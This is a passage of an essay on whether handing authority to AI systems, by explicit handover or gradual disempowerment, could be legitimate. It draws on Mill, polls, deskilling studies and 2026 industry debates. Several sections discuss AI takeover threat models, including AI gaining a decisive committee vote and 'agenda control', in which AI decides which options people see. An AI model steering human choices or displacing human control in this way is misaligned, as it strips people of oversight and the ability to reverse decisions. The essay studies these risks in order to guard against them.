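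If the growers have only lost some customers, they may not have been wronged. But if their incomes, courts and government all come to depend on systems they can't influence, they are living under someone else's power, and the cafés' contracts can't make that power legitimate.

Parfit's work supplies an ingenious defence against objections from future people, but the same argument would excuse slavery. Large social changes affect who meets whom, and so which children are born. After a century of automation, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, automation has not made them worse off. But a child whose parents met as slaves on a plantation may owe their existence to slavery, and can still object to being a slave.

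A fairer reply is that every generation inherits institutions it didn't choose. Thomas Jefferson disliked this enough to propose, in a 1789 letter to James Madison, that every law lapse after 19 years. Governments have generally let the living amend what they inherit instead, which is a reasonable substitute as long as the living are still able to do so.

### Giving up the power to choose again

John Stuart Mill thought that society should almost never interfere with choices that affect only the chooser, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he made an exception for people who sell themselves into slavery. He argued that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free", because we respect people's choices for the sake of their liberty, and this choice ends that liberty for good.

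Mill's argument against slavery contracts applies most easily to a handover. A parliament that gave an AI system permanent authority would be using its power to give that power up for good. In one way this is worse than selling oneself into slavery, because it binds other people too, including those who voted against the law and everyone born later. Nozick disagreed with Mill and thought a free society would allow slavery contracts, but he added that people may choose some things for themselves that nobody may choose for another. So even Nozick's view does not support a majority signing away everyone's authority.

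Gradual disempowerment fits Mill's argument less well, because there is no contract for a court to refuse to enforce. The café owner can cancel the software next month, and in theory so can everyone else, though the combined effect of their choices might be irreversible. A defender can add that relative disempowerment is much less severe than slavery. Comfortable people under AI rule might still choose their friends, their religion and how to spend the day, and these freedoms make up much of what Mill defended.

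Mill came closer to this situation in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he imagined a despot who governed perfectly. He expected people who grew up under such a ruler to stop thinking about public affairs, since their thoughts could change nothing, and to become passive in other ways too. This is a prediction about character rather than a condition of consent, and it could be wrong, since plenty of people today ignore politics and lead energetic lives.

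### Votes and public reasons

Individual consent is only one possible source of legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, compare it with two others, public reason and democratic authorisation. They study automated decision systems, such as software that screens job applicants or advises a judge on whether to hold a defendant before trial. They define power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests, and ask what could make such power permissible among free and equal people.

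Stone and Mittelstadt find that these systems often fail the test of consent, because people can't see how they work and have no real chance to avoid them. Public reason, which Rawls made famous, requires a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept. Stone and Mittelstadt think it can help but will leave many questions open. For example, reasonable citizens can agree that courts should be both fast and accurate, and still disagree about how many mistakes to accept in exchange for speed. They are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, in which citizens or their representatives approve a power through a political process.

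Defenders of delegation may object that most of it needs no new approval, since a firm with the right to hire people presumably has the right to use software to help. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that existing legal powers may already cover insurers, lenders and employers. But they argue that when someone new gains power, or the power itself changes, a new relationship begins that requires its own justification. Their example is COMPAS, a program that assesses the risk defendants pose. It gave a company, Northpointe, influence over detention that had belonged to the state. Similarly, a café owner's right to choose suppliers may extend to the owner's software, but a company whose software directs a million cafés has a power over coffee growers that none of the owners had and so none could have given it.

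A vote could let people decide on the combined effect of handing power to AI, which a million separate contracts can't do. It can also bind those who disagree, provided they had an equal say and can try to reverse the result later. The second condition is a problem for any permanent handover, however large the majority. Voters in Ohio also can't authorise power over growers in Ethiopia, who had no part in the vote.

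### The dispute of November 2026

People who expect AI to take charge don't always claim that anyone has approved of it. In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would increasingly run companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. On 18 November Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own opinion rather than OpenAI's.

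If Ball has described the industry correctly, it accepts AI rule much like Hume's passenger, who stays aboard because he sees no way off. Ball rejects this consensus and suspects that it exaggerates the speed of change. Someone who had learned ten years ago what AI can do today would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. But The Harvard Crimson reports that Ball also concedes that many basic principles of liberalism may have to go if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones. Respect for individual consent would presumably be among them.

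The argument became a public dispute on 25 November. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once evidence shows they are safer. Mills also quoted Amodei's past remarks about turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, along with his view that people would want to stay in charge of many matters even if they made worse decisions. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had spoken against letting AI take over society's decisions.

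Amodei replied the same day. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but has mixed views on letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender free will, and that Axios stood by its report. Mowshowitz found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover.

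Whatever Amodei believes, the distinction between tasks and governing works well for the cancer drug. People decide that they want a treatment, AI designs one, and doctors test it before anybody sells it. The distinction works less well for a mayor whose AI systems draft the budget, rank benefit claims, plan police patrols and answer letters. Each of these is a task, and the mayor signs everything. But suppose the systems send 400 recommendations a day and the mayor needs an hour to check one properly. In an eight-hour day the mayor can check 8, or 2%, and signs the other 392 on trust.

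Many tasks given to AI can add up to governing, even if nobody hands it an office. Whether they do depends on whether people still set the aims, can understand and reject the AI's advice, and have time to do so. Some tasks include setting aims. Mills notes that Amodei, in a 2024 essay, described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. The distinction between doing tasks and governing gives a society a reason to vote before AI begins to govern, but it doesn't identify which task should trigger the vote.

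Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that such a vote would come too late. For Lovely, a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build a technology meant to replace human labour. Anthropic once helped convene about 1,000 Americans to suggest changes to the principles that guide its AI, but Lovely regards this as little more than market research, because the company decides what to do with the answers. Amodei has proposed joint oversight by democratic governments, but as something that would take years. Lovely is right that asking people how to adjust a product isn't the same as asking whether they want it. But Lovely also assumes that they would all refuse, which is less certain if refusing also meant giving up the medicines.

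### What people tell pollsters and what they do

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. A further question found that 20% welcomed a world without work, 65% opposed it and 15% were unsure. These answers are especially relevant because they concern AI that works as intended.

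The answers depend on the question, however. In the Blue Rose poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast. These results show a clear wish for more caution, but no settled view on how much. All three polls surveyed only Americans, so they don't establish what humanity as a whole thinks.

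Meanwhile, AI use is rising. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Yet 64% chose the statement that by replacing people in most tasks "AI will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life". The other 36% chose the one saying that AI would help people find greater purpose by freeing them from routine tasks. Among users, 39% said they were growing too dependent on AI for answers.

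People can use AI and oppose being ruled by it without contradicting themselves. Someone can ask a chatbot for a recipe and still want humans to run the courts. Likewise, the passengers in Ithaca drove to work but wanted the trains to continue. Rising use is good evidence that people find AI helpful given their available choices, but not that they approve of what those choices lead to.

The polls make it hard to claim that Americans have agreed to AI rule by using AI, since most of them reject it when asked. But the polls don't show that people are using AI against their will. Rainie and Anderson found that 49% of adults without jobs use a language model every week, and no employer is making them. The polls also don't show what people would give up to keep humans in charge, since pushing an imaginary button requires no sacrifice.

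A majority in a poll can't by itself make a power legitimate or illegitimate, and opinion may change. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that people become less willing to question an institution as it becomes part of their daily lives. If most people come to approve of AI rule after living with it for twenty years, some of that approval may come from good government and some from habit, and a pollster would have trouble telling them apart.

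## Whether people could take the power back

Whether people stay when they are free to leave is a better test of their approval than a poll. Permission that people can withdraw binds them less, so it needs less justification. A tenant may safely take a flat without meeting the neighbours if they can leave at a month's notice, but they would want to know much more before signing a ninety-nine-year lease. Similarly, it matters less that café owners can't foresee where delegation leads if they can all reverse it once they see the results.

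An owner who has let an AI buy the coffee can cancel the contract, but must then know how to buy coffee or find someone who does, and some growers must still be willing to deal with a person. A country that wanted its decisions back would need people able to make them and institutions able to enforce the change.

### Forgetting how

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the loss of ability "enfeeblement". In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that civilisation has survived only because each generation taught the next, which by his estimate has taken about a trillion person-years. People made that effort because nobody else could run the farms and hospitals. Once machines hold the knowledge and can act on it, the practical reason to spend twenty years training a doctor disappears. People would stop learning skills they expected machines to supply, and after a generation or two no teachers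 would be left. Nobody could then take the work back, even if every machine remained obedient.

Russell is mostly concerned about people who never learn a skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling", the failure to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it. Deskilling, the loss of an ability someone already had, is easier to detect because there are earlier results to compare. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, adds that the remedy for deskilling is simple in principle, since people can go back to practicing. But this works only while somebody can still teach the skill.

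Russell's claim about incentives is the weak point in the argument, because people learn many things they don't need. Chess, for example, is thriving decades after computers became unbeatable at it. But people choose hobbies they enjoy, and few would study water regulation for pleasure.

In *The Glass Cage* (2014), the writer Nicholas Carr describes aviation as an early case of deskilling. He reports that the pilot of a typical passenger flight holds the controls for about three minutes. He discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. After ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, a co-pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. Carr also cites a simulator study in which pilots who had recently flown more by hand made better landings with a damaged engine.

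Automation has nevertheless helped to make flying much safer, as Carr accepts. But as *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes more generally, more reliable systems erode the skills people need when those systems fail. Airlines regularly send pilots back to the simulator to counter this, because regulators insist on it. A passenger choosing the cheapest ticket would probably never have asked for that training.

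The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the argument to moral skill in a 2015 paper, "Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age". Following Aristotle, Vallor holds that people learn to judge well by repeatedly facing situations that require it. Someone whose robot looks after an ageing parent avoids much tedium, but also loses practice in being patient and noticing what another person needs. Vallor allows that well-designed technology could also improve moral skill.

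In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, Green draws on Vallor to argue that people who choose their goals but depend on AI for every means of achieving them become "enslaved masters". Most of us already depend on other people for nearly everything, and couldn't make a pencil ourselves. Green replies that when we delegate to another person, somebody still knows how to do the job and can explain it. That is a good answer for now, but it would fail if AI could also teach people the job and they made the effort to learn it.

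### Endoscopists and chess players

The best-known field evidence of deskilling by AI comes from four Polish clinics that introduced software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies (Margaret Zhou, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. They found adenomas in 145 of the later procedures (*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning), compared with the roughly 184 expected at the earlier rate.

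The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so something else may have changed. Zhou points out that it doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The patients also differed, but the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that difference alone should have raised the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) says is hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. But advanced adenomas are usually larger, and a tired or less attentive doctor might miss smaller adenomas first.

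A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the clinics removed it. Less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rates before AI and after its removal were not significantly different. Experienced doctors' rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal, which was also not a significant change.

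The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore fade after doctors stop using AI, which would be encouraging for anyone hoping to reverse delegation. But the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Two of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 procedures in the last phase.

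A chess experiment bears more directly on consent. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani trained more than 200 students for three months with an AI tutor. All the students received automatic tips at important moments, but one group could also ask for help at any time, including for the best move. By the end, students in that group were asking for the best move every three or four moves. They improved by 30%, while the other group improved by 64%, and a gap remained weeks later.

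The students said they knew too much help would hurt their learning, and many enjoyed the training less because of it. Nobody had deceived them, and they could have ignored the button. Their choices seem to meet the usual conditions of consent, yet many of them didn't want the habit those choices produced. This suggests that better information alone may not keep delegation within limits people would endorse.

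How people use AI also matters. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a short set of fraction problems and then removed it. In their second experiment, which analysed 585 people, those given the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those without it. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this gap may partly reflect differences between the people who ask for hints and those who ask for answers.

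Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, ran an experiment with 704 people to test whether a change of design could help preserve skill. Some saw feedback between exercises on how much help they had requested and what it meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they asked for a complete answer and raised their odds of success on a later unaided test by about half. Offering points for doing more of the work had no detectable effect. But in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for AI more often when each request cost them less. Good design can evidently preserve some skill without a ban, though a fractions test taken minutes later is weak evidence about skill over a career.

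### Is governing just another skill?

People have given up many skills without obvious harm. Few of us can spin wool, shoe a horse or find a square root by hand. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the thin evidence on AI with a large body of research on earlier technologies that points the other way.

Some lost skills turn out to matter, and people recover them. The United States Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to make it pointless. In 2015 it began teaching the course again, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites. The navy could notice the weakness and order new lessons, and there were still people who could teach them because the Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped.

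Governing includes noticing such weaknesses and acting on them, so a society that can't do this has lost its usual way of recovering anything else it loses. Losing the ability to spin wool doesn't have that effect. But people don't need to understand every system they govern. A health minister doesn't need to know how to remove an appendix, only how to choose between advisers, see when results are bad and dismiss whoever is responsible.

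These abilities may be more fragile than technical ones. In a 2014 simulator study of 16 airline pilots, Stephen Casner and colleagues found that the pilots' manual flying skills remained fairly good despite little practice. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. Anthropic found something similar in a trial of 52 software developers who were learning a programming library. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz shortly afterwards, against 67% for those without, and the largest gap was on finding errors in code. The sample was small and the developers were beginners with that library, but people who supervise a machine need to be able to find errors.

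The Merovingian kings of the Franks are a rough parallel. Over several generations their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, took over the army and the administration while the kings kept the title. In 751 the mayor Pepin asked the pope whether a man without power should be called king. The pope said no, and Pepin took the throne. The best-known account of the kings as idle comes from a courtier of Pepin's son, so it may be unfair to them. But by 751 their competence hardly mattered, because nobody followed their orders.

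### Knowledge and alternatives

People can't correct a loss of influence they haven't noticed. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring how many major company decisions AI makes, how much it spends without supervision and how complex new laws have become. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes a more formal approach by the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to track which combinations of people and AI systems can decide an issue.

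If AI systems take two of the seats on a five-person committee that decides by majority, the three remaining people can still win any vote by agreeing with one another. If AI takes a third seat, people lose control because they can never win without an AI vote, even though this replacement looks the same as the first two. Boudreaux and Moon also describe "agenda control", in which people keep all five seats but AI decides which options they see.

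"Agency audits" are now being developed to assess how a new model would affect human decisions, so there are no results to judge yet. One measure would be how often people override AI recommendations, but a falling rate is hard to interpret. Doctors may override a good system less often because it is usually right, or because they have stopped checking. And if the AI has left out the best option, a person could override half its recommendations without ever seeing that option. An audit also doesn't give anyone the power to act on its findings.

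Limits on AI would preserve alternatives to it by keeping some people and human institutions at work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation. Since 2018, European data protection law has set one such limit by giving people a right not to be subject to certain important decisions made solely by machine, with exceptions that include explicit consent. In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so a bank can't escape the rule merely by having an employee pass on the score.

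The ruling helps with sham oversight, but it doesn't give the employee time to think. Kulveit and colleagues raise a broader objection: limits reduce AI's benefits, and the greater the reduction, the more reason firms have to evade them. If only some countries adopt limits, the strongest economies may end up in the countries where people have lost the most control. They therefore expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps. Stopgaps can be worth having, but only if there is a lasting solution to work towards.

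Taxing AI to pay people an income also once again leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues warn of a similar problem with culture, because a government that protects citizens from AI propaganda also gains power over what they read. Giving voters more power over the state doesn't fully solve this, since AI may be influencing the voters. People may still be better off with the income, but a payment the government can stop is a poor substitute for the bargaining power they have when it needs their work.

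### Authorisation and agreement

Asking the public how AI should behave could supply some of the collective approval that separate contracts lack. In Anthropic's public consultation, participants proposed principles and voted on one another's suggestions, and in 2023 researchers trained a version of Claude on the result. In their tests, it showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed about as well at language and mathematics. But Lovely's objection that the consultation resembled market research still applies, because the participants couldn't require Anthropic to sell that version.

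Plurality, meaning many AI systems and centres of power, would give people alternatives. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) warns that elections alone may not protect people once rulers no longer need their cooperation. He wants a balance in which no small group can dominate the rest. But like the American founders, he doesn't want power spread as widely as possible, because a world in which any malicious person could harm millions would also be badly balanced. One of his proposals is to make high-stakes AI actions always traceable to a responsible person or human-controlled organisation.

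This would help a coffee grower who wanted to know whom to sue. It would do less to restore human control, because a person can be legally responsible for decisions they don't understand. A deeper problem with plurality is that rivalry between independent firms and states drives delegation in the first place. The example of the hundred firms already had many centres of power. A café owner with ten AI suppliers can leave any one of them but may still be unable to manage without any AI supplier.

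Rivals therefore also need ways to reach agreements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that bargain for people, as well as better forecasting, including markets in which traders bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. The mediator read small groups' opinions on divisive political questions, drafted a statement for each group and revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

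Those groups only had to agree on some wording, and nobody lost money by breaking the agreement. States in an arms race would also need inspections and penalties. The mediator has some control over the agenda too, since it chooses which compromise people consider first. Even so, helping strangers find common ground is an achievement, and it suggests that humanity's lack of a common point of view, which Sutton claims, may not be permanent.

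### Whether any alternative is stable

These remedies also face Mowshowitz's December 2026 objection that every alternative to a handover, except not building superintelligence, is worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have nothing better to offer than vague talk of democracy. Even Barak, who hopes to keep well-aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them, says the current path leads to a loss of control.

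Mowshowitz is right that the remedies above don't yet form a plan. Most of them require somebody to give up an advantage that a rival could take. But an arrangement that needs constant upkeep can still last. Pilots would lose some of their skill without simulator sessions, and regulators have required those sessions for decades. Whether people could do the same for AI depends on how demanding the upkeep is and how many parties have to cooperate, and Mowshowitz doesn't estimate either.

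His exception is also an arrangement that each company or country could gain by breaking. But it would involve a few developers with enormous data centres, who are easier to watch than millions of firms using software. Some of those developers might welcome it. Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

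An agreement not to build superintelligence would also be much easier to reverse than a handover. People who regretted it could start building, with their skills and institutions largely intact. The agreement could still cause permanent harm, because people could die waiting for a treatment that superintelligence would have found.
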